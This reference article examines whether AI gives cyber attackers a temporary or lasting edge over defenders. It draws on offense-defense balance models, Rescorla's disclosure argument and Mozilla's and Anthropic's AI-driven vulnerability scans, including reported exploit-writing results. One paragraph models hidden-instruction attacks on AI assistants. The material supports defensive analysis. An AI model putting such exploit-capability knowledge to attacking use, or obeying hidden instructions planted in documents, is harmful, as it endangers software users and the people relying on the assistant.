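# Whether AI gives attackers a temporary or a lasting advantage over defenders

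## What it means for attackers or defenders to have the advantage

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to attack and to defend. A model that finds a security flaw in a program is as useful to a thief as to the company that wrote the program. Models with knowledge of virology and models that write convincing prose can also help both sides, though with important differences. Researchers, AI companies and governments disagree about which side will gain more in the long run. Some expect attackers to lead only until defenders have the same tools and have learned to use them. Others expect certain attacks, especially those that use pathogens or deception, to remain easier than defending against them, however good the tools become.

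Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out the first view, that attackers' advantage is temporary, on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They still expected such models to help defenders more than attackers once security practice had reached a new equilibrium, though the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". They based this partly on the history of fuzzers, which are programs that feed other programs huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers raised the same fear when they arrived, and attackers did find flaws with them, but fuzzing is now a routine part of securing open-source software. They also argued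 that developers can run a model over new code before releasing it, and so before attackers can examine it.

Fuzzers are a single, imperfect precedent. A fuzzer produces crashes and leaves a human expert to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview wrote working exploits overnight for Anthropic engineers with no security training. Anthropic, which expects the spread of such models to turn out well, also sells them. To give defenders a head start during the transition, the company released the model first to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, in a program called Project Glasswing. In June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it hoped for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

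Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology favors the attacker, because pathogens spread on their own while defenders must organize a response across whole populations. He thinks future technology could conceivably change this, and that the problem is more tractable in computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

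The case is less developed for persuasion. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) lists tasks that AI makes easier for a manipulator: producing plausible content, fitting it to an audience, translating it, and inventing people who appear to agree with it. PauseAI, a campaign group, writes on its web page *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that "the offense seems to be winning" in the contest between AI-written text and the tools meant to detect it, and cites OpenAI's decision to discontinue its own detector. Both observations are about present tools. Whether deceivers would keep their lead against defenders with equally good tools is a separate question, and asking it properly requires some definitions.

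### A ratio of costs

Scholars of war have long argued about the *offense-defense balance*, which originally meant how easily one state's army could take another's territory. More broadly, it means how much a defender must spend, relative to an attacker, to limit a given attack to a given level of success.

Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year protecting its patient records, and a criminal gang would then have to spend $250,000 for an even chance of stealing them. The balance for that theft is 4, because to keep the odds even the hospital must spend four dollars for each dollar the gang spends. If the gang needed $2 million, the balance would be 0.5 and the hospital would have the advantage. A balance above 1 favors the attacker, meaning that a defender who only matches the attacker's spending will do worse than the chosen standard, which here is even odds. Who wins also depends on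 how much each side can spend. A rich bank can hold off poor thieves at a balance of 4, and a village clinic can lose to a foreign intelligence service at 0.5.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave the idea a general form. Let A be the attacker's investment and D the defender's, and let F(A, D) be the degree of success that the attacker can expect from that pair of investments. Choose a level of success S\*, such as a 50 percent chance of getting the records. Then

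balance = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*)

The result depends on the chosen S\*. A gang that wants to be nearly certain of success may need $1.5 million where an even chance costs $250,000, and the balance for near-certainty is then about 0.67. It also depends on D itself, which older definitions had overlooked. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, had given the example of a state that must invest $3 million to defeat one that has invested $1 million. He called this a balance of 3:1, as if $6 million would then be exactly enough against $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a border wall. A wall along half the border is nearly useless, since the invader walks around it, so the money for the second half buys far more protection than the money for the first. (Lynn-Jones also put the attacker's spending on top of the fraction, so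 that a large number favors the defender. With the defender's spending on top, as here, his example comes to one third.)

Garfinkel and Dafoe allow each side's spending to be measured in military capabilities or in the welfare it gives up, rather than in money. For the hospital, D should therefore include both the technician's salary and the hours in which doctors cannot open a patient's file because the technician is updating the server. AI may reduce the salary without reducing those hours.

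### How often attacks happen, and how much harm they do

Writers often use "offense-defense balance" for other quantities as well. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found the term used for relative expense, the likelihood of attack, the extent of the damage and the power to coerce. These quantities can move in different directions.

In the hospital example, suppose AI makes everything ten times cheaper for both sides. The hospital now gets its old level of protection for $100,000, and the gang gets its even chance for $25,000, so the balance is still 4. But many more criminals can raise $25,000 than $250,000, so the hospital should expect many more attempts if it doesn't spend its savings on more protection. If both sides keep spending the old sums, each gets ten times the effort. The result is then harder to predict, and depends on how F changes as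 A and D grow together.

Attacks can also be rare where attacking is easy. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks have been extremely rare, and cites David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, as saying the main reason is that most people do not want to commit terrorism. High costs do not always deter attackers, either. The United States and Israel used malicious software called Stuxnet to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimated in a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the program back by less than three months. Most of the expense went into learning how the centrifuges worked, which required spies as well as hacking. The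 defender had the advantage by the cost ratio, but the attack went ahead because both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at much more than either was spending.

Recent data on software flaws show that two reasonable measures of the balance between attackers and defenders can give very different results. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. The share fell because the list of known flaws had grown, so it shows a large improvement for defenders even though attackers were as active as before. Neither measure is enough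 to determine which side has the advantage, because that also depends on what each side spent.

The balance also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. Amodei worries more about biology than about computer break-ins partly because break-ins are much less likely to kill people. A balance of 4 for stolen patient records is a serious nuisance, but a balance of 0.5 for an engineered pandemic, which nominally favors the defender, might still be intolerable if a single success could kill millions.

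### A test for whether the advantage lasts

The two views differ on whether the attacker's advantage would last once attackers and defenders had the same mature tools and enough time to use them. An advantage that would disappear under those conditions is a *transitional advantage*, and one that would remain is a *permanent advantage*.

The experiment is easiest to run in software, and describing it requires four terms. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, so the defender has had zero days to fix it. A *patch* is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that a stranger could use to crash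 machines over the network. If an attacker had found it first, it would have been a zero-day. OpenBSD's developers have since patched it.

Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are different skills, and AI models acquired them at different times. Carlini and colleagues had an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits, and it succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. So for a short period, until the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model was much better at finding vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do, than at building exploits, which only attackers and testers need to do.

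The test is whether the attacker's advantage persists once defenders have the same AI tools. If an attacker uses a model to find a zero-day, a defender with the same model can find the flaw in the same code and patch it, which leaves one fewer for attackers to find. If this can continue until few flaws remain, the advantage was transitional, and the dangerous period is the one that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, when AI finds vulnerabilities quickly and people patch them slowly. Biology may be different. Even if defenders had a vaccine design within an hour of the first case, people would still have to manufacture and administer the vaccine while the infection spread. If no tool shortens that delay enough, and nothing else stops the spread in the meantime, the attacker's advantage is permanent.

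*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a small laboratory version of the test, in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems against live opponents and lost points if their own services went down. When a defense counted only if it kept the service running, attackers and defenders succeeded at rates that did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must win whenever both sides have AI. It supports the optimists less strongly, because there may still be a difference too small for the contests to detect. The contests also left no time for slow work, such as rebuilding old software, which would provide most of a mature defense's strength. Mosk's results come from the real world but do not meet the test's first condition, because the firms being compared did not have the same tools.

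Under the definition above, an attacker's advantage is permanent only if it persists when defenders *use* their tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that lag behind in security, points out that any theory will favor an attacker who spends something over a defender who spends nothing. A clinic that never installs a patch will stay vulnerable for as long as it exists, but the attacker's advantage is still transitional because the clinic could fix the problem. A transitional advantage can therefore last a long time, and a new generation of models can start another transition before the last one has ended.

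### The objection that no single balance exists

Even with these definitions, Slayton rejects the general question for computer networks. In the Belfer Center brief, Slayton argues that it makes sense to speak of a balance only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Covertly wrecking a centrifuge costs far more than getting into an office network, though both count as "cyber". Slayton adds that costs also depend on skill at managing complicated systems, and that much of what looks like an attacker's advantage comes from bad management by defenders.

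Lohn reached a similar position after collecting nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense and forty-eight propositions about the character of such conflict, and asking how progress in AI might alter each one. He listed forty-four expected effects but gave no overall verdict. Many of the effects oppose each other. AI will produce more code for defenders to protect, but it will also check code that nobody had the patience to check before. It can replace the employee who clicks on a bad link, but the replacement may be a program that attackers can deceive in new ways. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and they could not support a verdict without estimates of which effects are large.

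The balance also depends on who the opponents are. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, and they distinguish the balance between two particular opponents from the balance in a whole system of them. Two countries that threaten each other have two balances, one for each direction of attack, and these can differ widely if one country has built up its hackers and the other its defenses. Improving one balance may leave others unchanged or make them worse. A country that secures its banks against criminals has done little to stop a foreign spy service from stealing its defense ministry's email, and the criminals may attack hospitals instead.

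This objection holds against general claims such as "AI favors defense". It is much weaker against the ratio itself, which was always relative to a given attack. It also doesn't rule out generalizing, because two attacks on quite different targets may have similar balances for the same reason. For example, in both of them a defender who finds the weakness may be able to remove it permanently. But finding such a reason requires examining particular attacks step by step, to see how better tools change each side's costs and whether the attacker's advantage would last once defenders had a chance to catch up.

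## A model in which more effort first helps attackers, then defenders

AI tools usually reach both attackers and defenders, so they raise the effort of both. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides increase their efforts, for example by doubling them. In their models, the increase helps the attacker if both sides start from a low level of effort, and the defender if they start from a high level. They call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, and it is the main theoretical reason to think that AI might give attackers only a temporary advantage in software.

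In this argument, a better tool counts as extra effort. A team whose new software finds two flaws a week instead of one has doubled its effort, even if its budget is the same.

### Two searches of the same program

Suppose a program contains N vulnerabilities. An attacker puts effort A into looking for them and the defender puts in effort D, and one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a vulnerability that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search, and each unit of effort finds as many as the last until none remain. The attacker can then expect this many zero-days:

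min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The term min(N, A) is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest of the formula is the share of all vulnerabilities that the defender misses. For a program with 10 vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero-days |
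|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker finds more flaws in every row, but after the second row the defender removes them faster than the attacker's extra effort can offset.

The ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's follows the same curve. To expect one zero-day against a defender who spends 2, the attacker must spend 1.25, because 80 percent of the flaws it finds will be usable. The ratio is then 1.6. If the defender spends 5, the attacker must spend 2, and the ratio rises to 2.5. If the defender spends 9, the attacker must find all ten flaws to expect one zero-day, and the ratio falls to 0.9. If the defender spends more than 9, no amount of spending by the attacker is enough. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, which is the risk that *Uplifted Attackers, Human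 Defenders* describes for lagging organizations.

In practice, the last flaws are harder to find than the first. Suppose each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, including flaws the same side already knows about. With 10 units each, both sides find only about 6.5 of the 10 flaws on average, and the attacker can expect 2.3 zero-days instead of none. With 30 units each, the attacker can expect about 0.4. The number of zero-days still rises and then falls, but it falls much more slowly and never quite reaches zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe also tried diminishing returns and found that the basic mechanism still held.

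### Four conditions that produce the pattern

The same rise and fall appears in their model of a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten places where an army could attack, each with room for one unit of force, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at each place. The attacker sends one unit to each of two places, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets a total of 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at each place, which is just enough to stop one unit, and nothing gets through.

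Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. A long Allied deception campaign made Germany spread its forces over many possible landing places. The Allies still struggled on the beaches, and at least one beach was so crowded that more troops would have helped little. With much larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible landing place more easily.

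To explain what the two models have in common, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe an *attack surface*, meaning all the points at which someone can attack a target. In the invasion the points are places along the front, and in the software model they are vulnerabilities. Each side covers some points better than others. Four conditions are together sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- *Local defense superiority*: an attack on a point that the defender has covered as fully as possible will almost always fail. A vulnerability that the defender has patched, for instance, no longer works against that program.
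- *Defensive saturation*: with enough effort, the defender can cover every point of the attack surface that fully.
- *Gap exploitation*: at some lower level of effort, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and so to succeed there.
- *Aggregative success*: success at a single point gives the attacker some real success overall, while failure at every point means that the whole attack fails.

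When neither side makes any effort, no attacks succeed. As effort grows, gap exploitation lets the attacker win at one point, and aggregative success means that winning there counts toward the whole attack. With enough further effort, the defender saturates the attack surface. Because of local defense superiority, the attacker then fails at every point, so the whole attack fails.

The conditions are not necessary, so a domain that lacks one of them might show the same pattern for another reason. They also do not specify how much effort saturation takes. A defender who would need a thousand years of searching to reach it is, in practice, still on the rising part of the curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and attacks with pathogens to later work.

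### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

An older argument holds that the search for vulnerabilities does defenders little good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a well-meaning researcher who discovers a flaw that nobody seems to be exploiting. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the patch. Call the cost of those break-ins C_public. If the researcher says nothing, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret break-ins, at a cost of C_secret, followed by the public ones once the flaw comes to light. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

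p × (C_secret + C_public) > C_public

If secret break-ins do a fifth as much harm as public ones, p has to exceed 83 percent. Even if attackers were sure to find the flaw eventually, not disclosing it would at least delay the harm.

Rescorla could not observe p directly, so he checked whether new discoveries became rarer as a program aged, as they should if researchers had already found a large part of the pool. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, in a US government index of vulnerabilities downloaded in May 2003, and found no statistically significant decline in discoveries for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even a calculation that deliberately exaggerated the decline put the average time to discovery at about four years. The pool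 therefore seemed very large, and p correspondingly small.

Rescorla acknowledged that the evidence was weak in both directions. The index contained many errors, and the analysis could not account for changes in effort. The number of discoveries might have held steady because researchers were looking harder as flaws became scarcer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives much the same result when effort is low. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and each side finds 10. The attacker can expect to keep 9.9 of its 10. If both sides double their efforts, the attacker keeps 19.6 of 20, nearly twice as many as before. But if each side finds 900, the attacker keeps 90, and if each finds 950, it keeps only 47.5. Whether more effort on both sides helps attackers or defenders therefore depends on what share of the flaws defenders can find, so Rescorla could have been right about the software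 of 2003 and still be wrong about a period in which AI finds most of the flaws in a program.

### When both sides find the same flaws

Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws in random order. Simon (2004) objected in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that long experience suggested otherwise and that the bugs one person finds are likely to be the ones others find. In a reply that Simon quoted, Rescorla asked how, in that case, obvious errors could persist for so long in popular code.

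This kind of overlap helps defenders, because a flaw that both sides find does not become a zero-day. In the earlier example of a program with 10 flaws, if each side finds 5 and the discoveries are independent, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days. If both sides find the flaws in the same order, the attacker gets none as long as their efforts are equal. An attacker who searches harder and finds 7 flaws to the defender's 5 gets 2 zero-days if the order is the same, compared with an expected 3.5 if the discoveries are independent.

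Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might overlap more than human researchers, who search in more idiosyncratic ways. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because the extra effort could help attackers at first, while the extra overlap would help defenders immediately.

People who use AI to look for bugs have begun to find some of the same ones. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project receives more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, described independent groups with language models reporting the same flaw before the software's developers had announced it. Duplicates would be rare if researchers were drawing at random from an enormous pool of flaws. Either the tools lead researchers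 to the same flaws or the pool of flaws the tools can find is fairly small, and both possibilities are good for defenders in the model.

Different AI models find only partly overlapping sets of flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small, inexpensive models the source files containing 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had discovered earlier. In the main version of the test, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. These results probably overstate how much AI searches overlap in general, because the models were told which files to examine and the test used only flaws that an AI had already found. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three other models a similar test with six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, and the models succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts. So a defender should not expect an ordinary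 model to find the same flaws as an attacker's much stronger one.

Overlap also leaves defenders less time to patch, which the formula cannot show because it does not include time. According to a message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), someone else may find a flaw while developers are keeping it secret and preparing a patch. A friendly finder would send the developers a duplicate report, but a hostile one could begin attacks before the patch is ready.

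### Missile defense as a counterexample

More effort on both sides doesn't always end up helping the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that tries to shoot down incoming missiles with missiles of its own. The attacker launches A missiles and the ship launches D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If each missile faces D/A interceptors, it survives all of them with probability (1 − P)^(D/A), so the expected number of hits is

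Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), interceptors work 80 percent of the time (P = 0.8) and the ship fires two at each missile. Then 4 percent of the missiles get through. An attack with 100 missiles produces 4 hits, and one with 1,000 missiles produces 40, even though the ship also has ten times as many interceptors. To limit the larger attack to 4 hits, the ship would need between three and four interceptors for each missile. The balance keeps moving toward the attacker as both arsenals grow.

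Missile defense does not meet the condition of defensive saturation, which requires the defender to block every path an attack could take. An interceptor that destroys a missile satisfies local defense superiority, but a ship would have to fill the air with interceptors to block every path, and long before then they would get in one another's way and destroy one another. A patch stops every later attack that relies on the same flaw, so stopping a thousand attempts takes the defender no more effort than stopping one, whereas each missile requires a new interceptor.

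Defense against swarms of armed drones may fall between these cases. Defensive drones could hover around a ship, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, which makes saturation more plausible than for missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms would eventually favor the defender.

### When new flaws keep arriving

Programmers add new flaws as they add new code, so Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run conclusion holds only if defenders find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, expresses this as an equation for the pool of undiscovered flaws in a system. New code adds flaws to the pool, while discovery and the retirement of old software remove them. If no new flaws come in, discovery eventually empties the pool. If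 flaws keep coming, better tools cause a burst of discoveries of old flaws, and then the discovery rate settles at a level set by how fast new ones arrive.

A simple calculation, which is this reference's own illustration and comes from neither paper, shows how arriving flaws change the result. Let r new flaws arrive each month. Attackers find any given flaw at rate a, and defenders find and fix it at rate k, so k = 1 means that defenders take a month on average and k = 10 means that they take about three days. The chance that attackers find a flaw first is a/(a + k). They therefore gain

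r × a ÷ (a + k)

zero-days a month. They can use each one until the defenders find and fix it, which takes 1/k months on average, so at a typical moment they hold

r × a ÷ ((a + k) × k)

The table works this out for several cases, starting from ten new flaws a month and equal speeds.

| Situation | r | a | k | Zero-days gained per month | Zero-days held on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
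| Both sides ten times faster | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Both faster, ten times as many new flaws | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Both faster, a tenth as many new flaws | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Equal progress does not reduce the number of zero-days that attackers gain, because they still win half the races. It does reduce the number they hold at any one time, because each zero-day now lasts about three days instead of a month. This may hardly affect a thief who needs an hour to copy a database, but an intelligence service that wants to store zero-days for a future crisis would keep losing the ones it had.

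The two goals differ more sharply in their cost ratios. Assume that a given search speed costs both sides the same. With ten new flaws a month, attackers who want to gain one zero-day a month need a ninth of the defenders' speed. The cost ratio therefore stays at 9 however good the tools become, which is a permanent advantage by the definitions used here. If the attackers instead want to hold one zero-day on average, the ratio is also 9 against defenders with k = 1, but it falls to 1 at k = 5, and at k = 10 or more no attacker is fast enough, so this advantage is transitional. These figures depend on how many zero-days the attackers want. If they want to gain five a month instead of one, for example, the ratio is a constant 1.

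The last two rows of the table concern r, which neither side's search speed affects. If AI leads programmers to write ten times as much code with the same density of flaws, attackers gain ten times as many zero-days, and faster fixing only returns their holdings to the starting level. If developers use the same tools to catch 90 percent of flaws before release, as Carlini and colleagues hope they will, both numbers fall by 90 percent. This helps so much because it removes flaws before attackers can look for them.

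### Finding flaws and fixing them

The illustration treats finding a flaw and fixing it as one step, with a single rate k. Faghani separates them and limits how fast each organization can make repairs. If an organization's tools find ten genuine flaws a month and its staff can fix eight, the backlog grows by two every month. In Faghani's simulations of 260 connected systems, faster discovery led to longer backlogs and more break-ins. But in this model, only known, unfixed flaws expose a system to attack. The model leaves out the main reason to look for flaws, which is that attackers might find them first, so discovery is bound to look dangerous. The simulations show how a backlog can undo the benefits of discovery, but not whether an organization would be safer if it looked for fewer flaws.

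*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) models both the race and the separate repair step. It covers attacks on AI systems themselves, such as a document with hidden instructions for the AI assistant that reads it. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a plan and the other responds. Here the defender first decides how much to invest in discovery and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The probability that the attacker wins is its discovery rate divided by the sum of the two sides' rates, the same fraction as a/(a + k) above. The expected time under attack is that probability divided by a separate repair rate, which determines how long a successful attack lasts.

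In the illustration, equal progress cut the number of zero-days attackers hold from 5 to 0.5 only because defenders also became faster at removing flaws that attackers already had. Suppose AI makes both searches ten times faster, but defenders still need a month to remove such a flaw. Attackers then gain five zero-days a month and hold five, exactly as they did at the start.

Majumdar and Chavan's attacker can also decide that searching isn't worth the cost. It gives up when

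discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity ÷ cost of effort

where the two rates on the left are the defender's, and the value of access is what the attacker gains for each unit of time that the attack keeps working. In their basic example the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, and the attacker succeeds half the time. If AI multiplies the attacker's productivity by ten and both of the defender's rates by ten, the left side becomes 100 and the right side 40, and the attacker stops trying. If the repair rate stays where it was, the left side is only 10, and the attacker again succeeds half the time. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks. The result also relies on the attacker's reward building up over time, so it offers less comfort against a thief who takes everything in the first hour.

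The paper also describes defensive saturation more exactly. If the list of possible attacks is fixed and finite, each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding each attack that still works, and repairs succeed and last, then the defender is certain to cover the whole list eventually. With 1,000 attacks and at least a 1 percent chance of finding each one per round, 1,152 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of having covered them all. If the list keeps growing, for example because the AI system accepts longer and longer conversations, the defender will still deal with each attack eventually, but may never have dealt with all of them at any one time.

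Defenders can reach saturation much sooner if each repair stops many attacks at once. Suppose testers examine one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair blocks only the attack that prompted it, blocking all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of ten, and one repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 520 rounds. A large family that testers rarely come across can still remain unblocked for a long time.

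## Finding and removing software flaws before attackers do

The people who maintain a program start with some advantages over outsiders in finding its flaws. They have the source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into machine instructions. They are free to test the program as hard and as long as they like, and they can examine new code before anyone else runs it.

These advantages matter more for some programs than for others. A bank can keep the source code of its payment system private, so outsiders can only send it requests over the internet, which the bank may notice. But anyone can download the source code of Firefox or OpenBSD and test a copy privately, so attackers have the same material as the developers. Commercial programs that people install on their own computers fall in between. They usually come without source code, but Carlini and colleagues found that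 Mythos Preview could reconstruct enough of it to exploit closed-source programs. Withholding source code will probably protect such programs less as models improve.

Scanning code before release is useful even when the code is public. Firefox's developers do much of their work in the open, so an attacker can read a change soon after they make it. But if a scan catches a flaw before the next release, most users never run the flawed version. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a plan to scan every change as it enters the code. Anthropic reported in June that many of its Project Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to check code before release.

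### How an AI audit works

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on a machine isolated from the internet, and asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. Many copies of the model then searched for flaws in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy worked on a different file, which kept them from reporting the same flaw hundreds of times.

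Each copy of the model read its file, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. Another copy checked whether the flaw was real and important. Human experts also checked the reports of the most serious flaws before Anthropic sent them to the developers.

The biggest improvement at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, came from having AI systems run the program. Its engineers had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws only by reading code, but this produced too many false alarms to be practical. A developer can spend hours refuting a false report that took seconds to generate. Newer systems have to produce a test case that triggers the flaw. Engineers can confirm many memory errors automatically with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program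 accesses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real.

The error rate was higher in a broader scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these serious findings and confirmed 90.6 percent. That is accurate enough to be very useful, but the reviewers still wasted time on the 165 findings they did not confirm.

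### What the scans found in Firefox and OpenBSD

Firefox's security team began scanning nearly 6,000 C++ files with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that this work led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. The increase came partly from the better model and partly from a system Mozilla had built between the two scans to run many searches at once, remove duplicates and pass the findings to engineers.

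SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that the official security notice for Firefox 150 credited Claude with only three entries, and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla explained in May that it had grouped the flaws its own staff found into a few large entries, three of which covered 316 bugs. It had rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of error, without building an exploit. Although most of the 271 were serious, an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

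Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, the April total included 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 came from further work with Mythos Preview and a third from other AI models. The remaining third, about 37 bugs, came from other methods such as fuzzing, and was more than Mozilla usually fixed in a month in 2025.

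The searches were cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. One of the flaws they found had been exploitable since 2010, even though researchers had tested the library with enormous numbers of random video files.

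Attackers can run the same searches at the same price, and they can also use the model to write exploits. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, so the experiment did not endanger users. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that the same improvements made the model better at writing patches. Companies may therefore find it hard to build a model that is excellent at repairing software but poor at attacking it.

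Carlini and colleagues found a similar result in a broader test. They ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. OpenAI has since reported comparable abilities in its own security model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that each let an ordinary user gain privileges they should not have.

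Even when searching for flaws is cheap, attackers and defenders can face different total costs. The attacker must still build an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe one Linux case in which this took under a day and cost less than $2,000. The defender must check and repair everything the search finds. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to do this.

### Mozilla's argument that flaws are finite

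Security experts have long said that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender must find them all. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats this and says the imbalance has historically favored attackers. Mozilla agrees that it has, but thinks the imbalance is ending.

Its argument starts with the two ways people used to look for flaws. Fuzzers were cheap but covered some parts of a program poorly. Experts who reasoned through the source code could find what fuzzers missed, but they were scarce and worked slowly. This suited attackers, who could pay an expert to spend months looking for one flaw. A defender would have had to pay for enough expert time to find every flaw, which nobody could afford. Mozilla and its competitors settled for making exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers could buy them.

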